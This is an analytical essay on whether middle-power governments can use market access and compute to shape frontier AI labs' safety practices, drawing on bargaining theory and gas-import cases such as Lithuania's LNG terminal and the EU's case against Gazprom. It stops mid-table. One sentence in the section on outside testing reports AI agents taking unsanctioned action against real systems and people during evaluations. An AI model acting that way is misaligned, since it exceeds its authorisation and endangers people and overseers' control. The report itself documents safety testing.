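# Whether middle powers can use compute and market access to shape frontier lab safety

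## What would it mean for a middle power to shape a frontier lab's safety practices?

A frontier lab is one of the few companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five leading developers. All five are American or belong to American companies. Their nearest rivals, including DeepSeek, are Chinese. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

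People elsewhere reach these models in three main ways. They use an app or a website, as most of OpenAI's roughly one billion users do. They can also pay for remote access, which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers, or buy the model as part of a cloud service from a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. In each case the model runs on computers operated by the lab or its cloud partner, so the customer can lose access overnight. The exception is open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these have lagged the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

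A lab's safety practices are the steps it takes to keep its models from causing serious harm, such as testing them for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse certain requests, guarding them against theft, and monitoring how they behave inside the company. Most governments have no direct say in these practices, but their citizens are still exposed to the results, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid is dangerous well beyond the country where it was built.

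### Which states are middle powers

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define a "middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but influences how models are deployed, bought and regulated. The definition depends on a state's position in the AI economy rather than its wealth, so their twenty cases include Kenya and Peru as well as Japan, Germany and the European Union as a bloc. A jurisdiction counts as hosting no frontier developer if, according to published third-party estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model using 10^26 or more arithmetical operations by 30 July 2026. The compute threshold comes from a Californian statute, Senate Bill 53.

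The threshold of 10^26 operations is meant to separate governments that can regulate a lab while it is developing a model from governments that encounter the model only once it is finished. France and Canada are close to it. The French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute is below the threshold, so Schwab and colleagues keep the two countries on the list. One large training run could change this, but because the threshold is fixed while the frontier moves, a company might cross it and still be well behind the leaders. Crossing it would not make the company independent either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's financing and customers.

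The United Kingdom is a more awkward case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which on a literal reading of the test ought to disqualify the country. Schwab and colleagues count it among the twenty anyway. The choice is defensible, because Google bought DeepMind in 2014, for around $500 million according to the think tank Chatham House, and the parent company in California owns the chips on which DeepMind trains its models. The British government has jurisdiction over the offices and many of the researchers, which neither Canada nor Japan has over any leading lab, but it does not make the final decision on what the lab builds. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place, and add that neither connection alone gives a government control.

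### Where the compute is

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. The American share is still rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number. Its share of compute is lower because many of those chips are less powerful.

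Estimates of AI compute in China and the middle powers depend a good deal on what is counted. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11% of the world total in electrical power but only 5% in processing capacity, since Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. It puts Europe at roughly 5%. Extrapolating from growth rates, supply bottlenecks and announced projects, *Compute Forecast* projects about 370 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide in 2031, with a little under 70% of it in the United States. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up disclosed expansion plans and gets a much lower total of 48.5 gigawatts for 2030, with 73% in the United States and China and the United Kingdom a distant second and third. The totals are too far apart to justify much confidence in either, but the American share is around 70% in both,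 so it is the safer figure to use.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the single cluster Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips.

Location is also a poor guide to ownership. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A data centre in Norway or Malaysia may well belong to one of them.

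### Two levers

A government without a frontier lab has two main things to bargain with.

One way a government can influence a lab is through market access. It can require the lab to meet a condition before offering a model in the country, or to keep offering it. The condition may be a law that binds every provider, as in the EU's AI Act, or a public purchasing rule under which the state, as a large customer, asks suppliers for evidence of safety. Its force depends on how much the lab would lose by leaving the market. Schwab and colleagues cite the view that several sizeable economies making the same demand would change developers' incentives wherever they are based. A small country making the demand alone may have to go without the product.

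The other lever is compute, and it takes two forms that different countries hold.

*Hosting* means letting a company build data centres on national territory and connect them to the grid. Energy-rich countries have the most to offer, and Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030. Companies want speed above all. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value, and that a company should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to start a year sooner. Countries that can connect a site quickly therefore have an advantage, but a host may lose the project if a safety condition slows the permit.

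*Supplying* means making the chips, memory or machines needed to build an AI data centre. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). South Korea is a leading producer of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, while European and Japanese firms supply lithography systems (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), optics, wafers and materials. These are chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that buyers cannot quickly replace a supplier. However, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, so a condition attached to a lithography machine would have to pass through a chipmaker, a chip designer and a cloud provider before it reached a lab.

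Governments do not always know which of these assets they have. Liu and Turobov compared AI policy documents from most of 47 countries and territories with their positions in the supply chain, and found mismatches in some countries. Policies tended to name finished products, such as language models, and omit the materials, packaging and networking equipment that these products depend on.

### Four levels of demand

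"Safety practices" covers requests that differ enormously in what they cost a lab. They fall into four levels, in rising order of cost.

*Disclosure* means that the lab tells the authorities or the public something it already knows. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Giving the same documents to a foreign government would take little extra work. Even so, the duties middle powers have written are often loose. Across all twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found only three provisions that set both a deadline for reporting a serious incident and a penalty for missing it.

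In *outside testing*, a lab lets someone else examine its model. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people nineteen times across ten capability test runs. A lab that agrees to such testing gives up some control over what becomes known about its product and may have to release it later, but it doesn't have to change anything. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have created a body with a mandate to evaluate models, but only one of those bodies, the EU's AI Office, has the power to act on what it finds.

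*Changes to the model or its safeguards* require the lab to build something different. For example, a regulator might order a lab to strengthen a model's refusals of requests about biological weapons as a condition of keeping it on sale. The AI Office can require mitigation of this kind, and can restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. A lab can cheaply write separate paperwork for each market, and can often switch on a filter for users in one place only, but retraining a model for a single market is expensive. A demand to change the model itself is therefore more likely to alter what the rest of the world receives, and the lab has more reason to fight it.

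*Limits on training or internal use* govern what a lab does before or without selling anything. A government might ask a lab to have outsiders review its precautions before it begins a training run above a certain size, or to monitor any unreleased model that runs research inside the company. Market access is a weak tool here because no product is crossing a border when the rule would apply. A government could still threaten to shut out the lab's other products, or use compute as leverage if the training took place on its soil or depended on its factories. Schwab and colleagues found that outside EU law and South Korea's AI statute, almost nothing in their sample places a duty on a model's builder before release.

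### Three aims that look alike

Most writing about middle powers and AI is about bargaining power, and much of it has nothing to do with safety. This writing tends to conflate three aims because the same assets serve all of them.

The most common goal is securing access to frontier models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) starts from the US order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users from Anthropic's two most advanced models. It suggests that the best option for some countries may be a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off again. A country that succeeds in this gets access to the models but doesn't change how safe they are.

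A second group of writers worries about political pressure. Brookings warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI could turn into subordination, with governments formally sovereign but unable to make choices that displease the supplier's home government. It recommends having enough capacity and choice among suppliers to withstand a threat. It opposes any use of Europe's or Asia's hold on chip-making equipment as leverage, because it thinks this would invite the confrontation a sensible strategy should avoid.

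Shaping a lab's safety practices means changing how the lab behaves, which is different from gaining leverage over it. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, rightly lists "building leverage" and "using leverage to make AI safer" as separate lines of work, since a government can build leverage for years without trying to use it for safety.

Shaping a lab's safety practices is the hardest of the three, partly because the lab is less likely to be an ally. A lab that wants customers abroad will side with a government seeking access, and may quietly do so when its own government threatens to cut those customers off. But when a government demands safer conduct, the burden falls on the lab. The government must also be ready to lose the models if the lab refuses, which is the loss that a policy of securing access is meant to prevent. Compliance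 is also harder to check, because a lab knows far more than any regulator about whether it ran a test properly, whereas everyone notices when a service stops working. And if the demand succeeds, the whole world shares the benefit while the country that took the risk bears most of the burden.

Some analysts conclude that middle powers should not try to shape frontier labs' safety practices. Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out, holds that using domestic regulation in these countries to constrain frontier development was always marginal and is now counterproductive, and that they would do better to govern how AI is deployed at home. The legal record suggests that most governments have already chosen to do this. Of the 382 relevant provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, only 85 are binding, half the jurisdictions have none that are binding, and most of the rules fall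 on those who deploy, buy or distribute AI systems rather than those who build the models. This record of what governments have tried does not settle what they could obtain if they tried harder, because few have made a serious demand of a lab and stood by it.

### Why energy is the comparison

Evidence about what dependent buyers can obtain has to come from an older industry, oil and gas. Importing countries have long relied on a few foreign suppliers, often state-owned or under close political control, for fuel their economies could not do without. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973 exposed this dependence, they spent fifty years looking for other suppliers, building emergency stocks and learning to use less, in the hope that a buyer who can wait or go elsewhere gets better terms. Middle powers now hear much the same advice about AI. The energy record is long enough to show which of those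 measures worked, and for what. Importers mostly wanted fuel at a bearable price and freedom from blackmail, which correspond to access and resistance to pressure in AI. They only occasionally tried to change how a foreign producer ran its wells and pipelines, for instance how much methane it let escape, and those attempts come closest to asking a frontier lab to change how it trains and tests its models.

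## When do alternative suppliers and reserves create bargaining power?

A buyer who can wait or go elsewhere can get better terms. Albert Hirschman applied this idea to relations between states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Any government can stop trade at its own border, and threatening to do so gives it leverage when the other country would suffer more. Suppose a small country sends 40% of its exports to a large neighbour, and these goods make up 2% of the neighbour's imports. The neighbour could find other sellers in weeks, while the small country might need years to find other buyers. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, Hirschman's founding idea was that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit the dependence this creates.

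Hirschman wrote about pairs of countries. In 2019, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea to networks and called it "weaponized interdependence". In Akimitsu's summary of their argument, a state with jurisdiction over a central node of a global network can deny its adversaries access (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

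Akimitsu measured the concentration of each stage of the AI supply chain with an index that adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a stage with one supplier scores 10,000. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, and advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, scores 8,100. Use of frontier models scores only about 1,150, roughly what nine companies of equal size would produce. Buyers of AI models have plenty of choice by this measure, but it does not account for where the suppliers are based. Having a second American lab to turn to protects a customer from the first lab's terms, but not from a US government order like the one of June 2026.

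The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have modelled these ideas formally. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, a dominant state's power comes from its ability to coordinate threats across unrelated relationships, so that a foreign company or government that refuses a demand in one area may suffer in several others. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) adds that specialisation and large scale, which make trade profitable, also make every other partner a poor substitute for the dominant one.

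This kind of power rises disproportionately as a state nears control of an input's entire supply. Clayton and colleagues therefore estimate that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key sectors. If so, the first independent source would be worth far more than the fifth. Their estimates concern American power in financial services and Chinese power in manufacturing, so applying them to AI models is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

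### How an alternative changes the price

A buyer still needs a way to value an alternative, and bargaining theory provides one. It models how two parties divide the gain from reaching an agreement. In John Nash's 1950 solution, the division depends on what each side gets if they fail to agree, known as the disagreement point. The predicted deal maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that point.

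Suppose a buyer values a month's supply at 100 and a seller can provide it for 40. A deal gives them 60 to share. If neither gets anything without a deal, Nash's bargaining solution is the price *p* that maximises (100 − *p*)(*p* − 40), which is 70. Each side gains 30.

Now the buyer also has a second supplier, which is less convenient or more expensive and would leave it with a gain of 40. There are two ways to include this option in the calculation, and they give different prices.

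One way is to treat the 40 as the buyer's fallback during the talks. The two sides then split only the remaining 20, so the buyer gets 40 plus 10 and the price falls to 50. The other way is to treat the 40 as a floor. The seller then has no reason to offer more than the 40 needed to keep the customer, so the price falls only to 60.

| Buyer's gain from the alternative | Price if it is the fallback during talks | Price if it only sets a floor |
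|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
| 25 | 57.5 | 70 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 50 | 45 | 50 |

The gap is clearest in the row for 25, where a mediocre alternative lowers the price by 12.5 in one model and by nothing in the other. The buyer gains 30 from the existing deal and would be worse off leaving, so the seller can ignore a threat to leave. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, calls this the outside option principle. An alternative improves a bargainer's terms only if it is better than what the bargainer would have got anyway. His example is an employee who earns £65,001 and threatens to quit for a job that pays £65,000.

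Economists had often used the fallback model without asking whether it fitted. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested it in the laboratory against the principle that an alternative is irrelevant unless a bargainer would actually take it. The principle performed well compared with the fallback model. The evidence comes from people dividing money under controlled conditions, but it supports caution when governments count every possible supplier as leverage.

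The right model depends on why the parties want to settle quickly. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses two reasons: delay hurts both sides, or the talks may collapse. Both lead to Nash's solution, but with different disagreement points. If the reason is delay, the disagreement point is what each side receives while the dispute lasts. If the reason is a risk of collapse that neither side controls, it is what each side would be left with after the collapse. An alternative that the buyer can reach only by choosing to end the talks sets the minimum value of a deal the buyer will accept, but it is not the disagreement point in either case.

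The price of 50 applies to a buyer that can draw on its second source while it negotiates with the first, as a gas importer can with a working terminal like the one Lithuania opened in 2014. It also applies to a buyer whose supply might fail because of a war or a third country's decision. The price of 60 applies to a buyer that would have to sign a long contract elsewhere and give up the original supplier. In AI, a ministry whose staff already use models from two labs has something close to a fallback. A ministry that would have to rebuild and retest its software before switching has at best a floor, and the cost of switching may make that floor too low to have any effect.

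Sellers have alternatives too, so diversification on both sides can end a relationship without improving anyone's terms. If a lab is short of computing capacity and could sell this month's share to another customer for 75, it will not accept 70. And if a deal is worth 60 in total, while the buyer's alternative is worth 40 and the lab's is worth 35, the two will part because no split of the 60 would give both sides as much as their alternatives.

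The floor model also assumes that a party can leave only after refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to match the alternative. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, report that the prediction no longer holds if a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer. The model then has several possible outcomes, some in which the other side believes a "final offer" and some in which it does not. A law with a fixed deadline resembles a final offer, so theory alone is not enough to predict whether a lab will believe it.

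### What a reserve adds

A reserve gives a buyer bargaining power by making it easier to wait for a deal. In the standard model, the parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes the eventual deal worth less to them. Binmore and colleagues show that when the rounds are very short, the split depends on the two sides' relative impatience. If the buyer discounts the future at rate *b* and the seller at rate *s*, the buyer gets *s*/(*b* + *s*) of the gain. A buyer who is twice as impatient as the seller therefore gets a third. In the example above, that is 20 of the 60, and the price rises from 70 to 80.

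Anything that makes it easier for a party to wait for a deal strengthens its bargaining position. Muthoo cites a union's strike fund, a manufacturer's warehouse of finished goods, and the year's supply of coal that the British government had the Coal Board build up before facing the miners' union. The same reasoning applies to emergency oil stocks. Stocks cost money to build and store, so they pay off only if they improve the terms by more than that cost.

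Suppose a seller cuts off supply to force a concession worth 200. The stoppage costs the buyer 10 a day and the seller 4 a day in lost sales. After 20 days the buyer has lost 200, the full value of the concession, while the seller has lost 80. If both sides expect the losses to continue at these rates, the buyer is in a very weak position. In the version of the model with a fixed loss per period, the side that loses less per period takes the whole gain, or all of it except one period's loss.

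If the buyer instead has a stock that lasts 60 days and reduces its loss to 2 a day, the seller loses more than the buyer by waiting. If the seller expects the buyer to use the entire stock before giving in, it must lose 240 to gain 200, so the cut-off is no longer worthwhile.

The advantage starts to shrink before the stock is empty. After ten days the seller has lost 40, which it cannot recover. Waiting out the remaining 50 days would cost another 200, the same amount it hopes to win, and holding out becomes more attractive each day after that. When the stock runs out, the buyer again loses 10 a day while the seller loses 4. A seller who knows the size of the stock can work this out and may refuse to settle from the beginning. Reserves are therefore most useful when the seller is unsure how long they will last, or when the buyer can use the time to bring in another supplier.

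### Two tests for a safety condition

The models so far concern a buyer who wants to pay less. A government that attaches a safety condition wants something closer to what Debaere (2025), in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics*, describes as inducing foreign entities to take actions they would not otherwise take. This works only if two conditions hold.

Under the compliance test, a lab will accept the condition if complying costs less than the market access it expects to lose by refusing. A lab that thinks the government is bluffing expects to lose nothing, so the threat gives it no reason to comply.

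Under the enforcement test, the government will carry out its threat if it gains more from enforcing the condition than it loses from reduced access to the models and any retaliation. More generally, Binmore and colleagues argue that the other side can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would be in the interest of the side that made it.

Suppose a lab earns 50 in a country and would spend 20 to meet the government's condition for market access. It would comply if it believed the government would otherwise shut it out. But if enforcement is worth 15 to the government, and the government would lose 40 by going without the models and another 10 from retaliation, it would give up 50 to gain 15. The lab can see this, so it doesn't comply.

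Diversification lowers the government's cost of enforcement. If another supplier could replace most of what the country would lose, the cost of losing the models might fall from 40 to 3. Enforcement would then cost 13 and gain 15, so the threat would be credible and the lab would comply at a cost of 20. A reserve can do the same for a limited time. It is less useful here than in a price dispute because a lab that withdraws over a safety rule may never come back, and a reserve cannot cover a permanent loss.

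Neither measure makes the market more valuable to the lab. If compliance cost 60 instead of 20, the lab would leave a market worth 50 even if it were certain that the government would carry out its threat, and the country would not get safer models. Diversification can even make the compliance test harder to pass. Suppose the government gets its alternative by moving 70% of the country's purchases to a rival. The original lab now earns 15 there, so a condition that costs 20 is no longer worth meeting. A government that wants influence over a lab should be able to switch to a rival while still buying a great deal from the lab, which is difficult and expensive to maintain.

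When the condition is a law that binds every provider, a rival lab counts as an alternative only if it will comply with that law. Having several suppliers gives a government no more bargaining power than having one if they all reject the rule.

The gain from enforcement may also be small. A buyer who walks away from an overpriced contract saves the money, but a government that excludes an unsafe model reduces only its use at home, and the country remains exposed to what people abroad do with it. The government's main reason to enforce may be that other labs will remember in the next negotiation whether it backed down.

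Governments can strengthen a threat by making it harder for themselves to back down. Muthoo describes how negotiators commit themselves in public before talks begin, so that they would lose their supporters' trust if they backed down. The tactic works only if that loss would be serious, and a government that answers to voters may find it easier to use than one that does not. A safety condition written into statute, with a regulator obliged to apply it, has a similar effect. But the lab may have made its own commitment, for instance by telling its other customers that it will never accept such a rule. If backing down would be too damaging for both sides, they end in a stalemate that neither wanted.

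Retaliation is the part of the enforcement test that a middle power controls least. Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant state's power comes from combining threats across different relationships. If they are right, such a state might punish an AI rule with a tariff or a restriction on finance, and a second supplier of AI models would not protect against either.

### Why a better price is easier to win than a change in conduct

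A seller that gives one customer a discount loses money only on that customer's purchases, as long as it keeps the terms confidential or refuses other buyers who ask for the same. A change in conduct is often harder to limit to one customer, particularly for a lab that trains one model and sells it everywhere.

Suppose a lab earns profits of 1,000 worldwide, including 30 from one country. A discount that takes a fifth of its profit there costs it 6, so it would stay. Retraining the model in a way that reduces profits by 4% everywhere costs 40, which is more than the 30 it would lose by leaving, so it would leave. If several countries that together provided 60 of the profit made the same demand, the lab would do better to comply. This result depends on retraining reducing profits everywhere. A filter that the lab can switch on in one country is more like a discount, because it mainly reduces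 profit there.

In one respect, it is easier for a government to ask a lab for a change in conduct than for a lower price. The seller loses exactly what the buyer gains from a price cut, whereas a safety measure may burden the lab little and be worth a great deal to the government. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a dominant state can build its power by exploiting this difference between an action's cost to the target and its value to the state demanding it. For example, promptly reporting a dangerous incident takes some staff time at the lab and could give a foreign government days of warning. The argument favours disclosure and some kinds of outside testing, but it is much weaker for limits on training, which are costly to the lab.

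The same paper compares pressuring companies with pressuring their governments. A state that presses a government gives up some of the advantage of targeting firms directly, but that government may be able to influence firms the state cannot reach. A middle power that wanted limits on training inside the United States would have to press the US government, and it would need something that government was afraid to lose.

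A buyer bargaining over safety also needs to observe the lab's conduct. It can read the price on an invoice, but must largely take the lab's word for how it tested a model. Muthoo illustrates the general problem with a house whose quality only the seller knows. The owner of a bad house has every reason to call it good, so the buyer discounts what any owner says, and the owner of a good house may fail to sell even though both would have gained. Buyers will likewise discount a careful lab's assurances unless an outsider can check them, and inspection may itself be the concession the lab is least willing to make. States that host the central nodes of a network can observe some of this conduct themselves, through the panopticon effect, but a country that only buys the finished service mostly cannot.

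A buyer also cannot use the same leverage both to lower the price and to obtain safety conditions. In the earlier example, a seller that receives 70 earns 30 and would accept a condition costing up to 30 rather than lose the sale. Once the buyer has used its alternative to push the price down to 50, the seller earns only 10 and would give up the sale rather than accept a safety measure that costs 15.

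## What did energy importers gain by diversifying their suppliers?

Gas is a better test of these models than oil. An oil importer that has a dispute with one exporter can buy from another and ship the oil by tanker, but a country with one gas pipeline usually has one supplier. Until 2014, Lithuania got all its gas from Gazprom, the state-controlled company with the sole right to export Russian gas by pipeline. Lithuania's pipelines connected it only to Belarus, Latvia and the Russian region of Kaliningrad.

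### Lithuania's discount

Lithuania, a small customer next door to Russia, paid more for Russian gas than larger customers further away, though estimates of the difference vary. The Moscow Times (2014) reported that Lithuania paid Gazprom $488 per thousand cubic metres, while the average price of Russian gas in the EU was $385. *Russia-Lithuania* (2014), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, cites Lithuanian sources who put the country's price 15% above the estimated European average. The Nordic Investment Bank's *Klaipeda LNG terminal* puts it 36% above the average German border price in early 2014.

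In 2010 Lithuania's government began work on an alternative, a terminal at the port of Klaipėda for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid so it can travel by ship. The terminal is a ship leased from the Norwegian company Höegh LNG. It stores the liquid and turns it back into gas, and can process up to 4 billion cubic metres (bcm) a year, more than the 2.54 bcm Lithuania used in 2014.

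Gazprom cut its gas price for Lithuania before the country's LNG terminal opened in October 2014. It had refused for years to discuss a reduction, but in May 2014 the Lithuanian regulator confirmed a cut of 20%, to run from July until the end of 2015. Hinchey puts the cut at 23% in *The Impact of Securing Alternative Energy Sources on Russian-European Natural Gas Pricing*. So an alternative source of gas can lower the existing supplier's price before it is available, provided the supplier can see that it soon will be.

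Gazprom was under other pressures besides the terminal. In 2012 Lithuania had taken it to arbitration in Stockholm, claiming €1.45 billion for overcharging since 2004 (the tribunal rejected the claim in 2016). In 2013 the government split up the national gas company, in which Gazprom held 37.1%, to end Gazprom's influence over the pipelines. The European Commission had also opened an antitrust case, and OSW thought Gazprom might have hoped that treating Lithuania better would count in its favour there. OSW also reported that only about a third of the reduction was a new concession, while the rest compensated Lithuania for earlier charges, back to 2013. On that reading, the new concession was worth about 7% of the old price, and the terminal was only part of the reason for it.

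Lithuania's import price for gas kept falling after 2014, but gas prices were falling everywhere. PortNews' *Seimas members visiting Klaipėda discussed benefits provided by LNG terminal* (2018) gives figures from the terminal's operator that help separate Lithuania's gains from the general fall. Between the first half of 2014 and the first half of 2018, Lithuania's import price fell from €29.84 to €20.60 per megawatt-hour, while the price on the British gas exchange fell from €24.07 to €20.49. Of Lithuania's €9.24 drop, €3.58 matches the fall in Britain, and the other €5.66 reflects the near disappearance of the premium Lithuania had paid over the British price.

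The operator gives the terminal too much credit for the lost premium. Gazprom's long-term contracts tied the price of gas to the price of oil, which collapsed in late 2014, so part of the premium would have disappeared anyway. Schulte (2019), in *Essays on Supply Diversification of the European Natural Gas Market*, notes that Gazprom might have been unable to charge a monopoly price in 2015 and 2016 even without the terminal, and leaves separating the causes to later research. The terminal and the legal pressure together therefore account for at most about 60% of the fall.

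Hinchey compared countries and found that those more dependent on Russian gas paid more for it. She estimated that Latvia could expect a price cut of around 11% if it bought 20% of its gas from Norway. The direction of the effect fits bargaining theory, but the comparison is weaker evidence of its size, because the less dependent countries in western Europe also had better pipeline links and more competitive markets.

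### Whether the terminal paid for itself

The European Commission's *Aid to Klaipedos Nafta* (2013) put the cost of Lithuania's LNG terminal infrastructure at €508 million in present value. Gas users paid for most of it through a levy on the transmission price. Lithuania also obliged heat and power producers to buy 0.54 bcm of LNG a year between them, the minimum needed to keep the terminal running. Gas consumption fell by 24% between 2011 and 2014, so the same costs had to be recovered from fewer sales. According to the European Commission's *Modification of aid for LNG Terminal in Lithuania* (2022), the government then spread the burden over all gas users and budgeted a further €277 million for 2016 to 2024.

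Hinchey calculates that the discount more than offset the yearly cost of acquiring the ship, but this depends on how much of the discount one counts. According to OSW, the company that negotiated the discount served about 40% of the market, or roughly 1 bcm a year. A 20% cut on that volume was worth about $100 million a year, a little more than the terminal's fixed costs, which Schulte puts at about €65 million (some $87 million at the time). If only the new concession counts, the discount was worth about $33 million a year and did not cover those costs by itself.

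Schulte shows why a country might sensibly buy LNG even when it costs more than Russian gas. In his model, Gazprom can supply gas for €70 per thousand cubic metres but charges €394 because it has no competitor. Lithuania then commits to buying 0.44 bcm of LNG a year whatever it costs. This leaves Gazprom with a smaller market, and its most profitable response is to cut its own sales by half that amount, 0.22 bcm. Total supply therefore rises by 0.22 bcm, which under Schulte's demand curve lowers the price by about €28 for every customer.

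The lower price saves Lithuanian consumers about €74 million a year, minus the loss on the LNG. They gain overall if the LNG costs less than €535, but it must cost no more than about €390 to cover the terminal's fixed costs as well. At the 2014 average world price of €445, the gain before fixed costs is only €39 million. Lithuania was lucky that LNG then became much cheaper. By early 2016 the energy ministry was reporting that Norway's Statoil had offered gas for that year at a lower price than Gazprom (Vaida 2016, *Lithuanian LNG Terminal is stimulating competition*).

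A government could still justify the terminal as insurance against a cut-off, which none of these sums include.

### The EU's case against Gazprom

Competition law let the EU press Gazprom in a way no single customer could. The Commission began inspections in 2011, opened formal proceedings in August 2012 and set out its objections in April 2015. *Upstream Gas Supplies in Central and Eastern Europe* (European Commission, 2018) describes Gazprom's strategy of separating eight national markets so that it could charge more in some of them.

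Gazprom's contracts banned customers from reselling gas across borders, or effectively prevented it through rules on metering and delivery points. This kept prices high in Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, because traders could not buy gas cheaply in one country and sell it in another. The Commission also suspected Gazprom of making supplies and prices in Bulgaria and Poland conditional on unrelated commitments about pipelines.

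Gazprom disputed all this but offered to change its conduct, and in May 2018 the Commission made the offer legally binding. According to the Lithuania Tribune's *European Commission*, Gazprom had to lift its restrictions on resale and enable gas to flow to and from the Baltic states and Bulgaria, which still lacked connections to other members. It also had to give customers a way to bring their prices into line with those on western European exchanges. Slaughter and May's *European Commission ends long-running investigation by accepting Gazprom commitments* says the terms would bind Gazprom for eight years. A breach could bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or about €8.6 billion based on its 2016 sales.

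Several governments in the region had wanted Gazprom fined for the years of overcharging, but *Gazprom escapes EU fine in antitrust probe over market position in CEE* (Kosc, 2018) reports that there was no fine. Settling also meant that the Commission never formally found an infringement, as *No fines for Gazprom’s monopolistic practices in Central Europe?* (Kardaś and Łoskot-Strachota) had warned the year before. Still, Gazprom had accepted legal limits on how it sold gas because Europe was by far its most valuable export market.

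The law and the new infrastructure did little for competition without each other, because buyers needed both the right to resell gas and a pipe to carry it to the neighbouring country. The commitments also constrained Gazprom only while it wanted to keep selling. In April 2022 it stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria, two of the countries the case was meant to protect, after they refused a new scheme for paying in roubles.

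### Ukraine buys Russian gas from someone else

Ukraine found an alternative to buying gas directly from Russia, though not a new source of gas. In April 2014, weeks after annexing Crimea, Russia raised Ukraine's price from $268.50 to about $485 per thousand cubic metres. In June it cut off supplies. Ukraine turned to its western neighbours Slovakia, Hungary and Poland, which could send gas back by adapting some of the pipelines built to carry Russian gas from Ukraine into Europe.

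Much of this "reverse flow" was Russian gas that European companies had already bought. Ukraine gained a different seller, a price closer to those on European exchanges, and protection from an embargo aimed at it alone. It bought about 5 bcm from the EU in 2014 and about 10 bcm in 2015, and stopped buying directly from Gazprom in November 2015. A steep fall in consumption, partly because of the war in the east, made this easier. In December 2017, two years after Ukraine stopped buying from Gazprom, an arbitration tribunal in Stockholm cut the quantity in their contract from 52 bcm a year to 5 bcm.

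The arrangement worked only because European companies did not honour bans on resale and Gazprom could not cut off their gas too. Gazprom seems to have tried, since the Lithuania Tribune's *Russia’s hold on the Baltics loosens* reported in 2014 that Poland, Slovakia and Romania were receiving less gas than usual. But Gazprom could not put heavy pressure on these countries without losing sales to much larger customers, and it still needed Ukraine's pipelines to reach many of those customers.

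### Who gains when someone builds a pipeline

Russia was diversifying too, to reach its customers without passing through Ukraine and Belarus. *Pipeline Power* (Hubert and Cobanli, 2012) estimated how three projects would change each country's share of the gains from the gas trade. Nord Stream runs under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. South Stream would have crossed the Black Sea to Bulgaria. Nabucco, which the EU favoured, would have brought gas from the Caspian and the Middle East through Turkey.

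Hubert and Cobanli measured bargaining power with the Shapley value, a standard tool for dividing a joint gain. For every possible group of countries, they calculated what the group could earn from trading gas with only the fields, pipelines and customers its members control, and how much more it could earn if a given country joined. That country's power is the weighted average of these added earnings across all groups. They assumed that existing pipelines could already carry all the gas worth trading, so a new pipeline could change only how the gains were shared.

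| Change in billion euros a year | Nord Stream | South Stream, once Nord Stream exists | Nabucco, once Nord Stream exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | +1.5 | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| Ukraine | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
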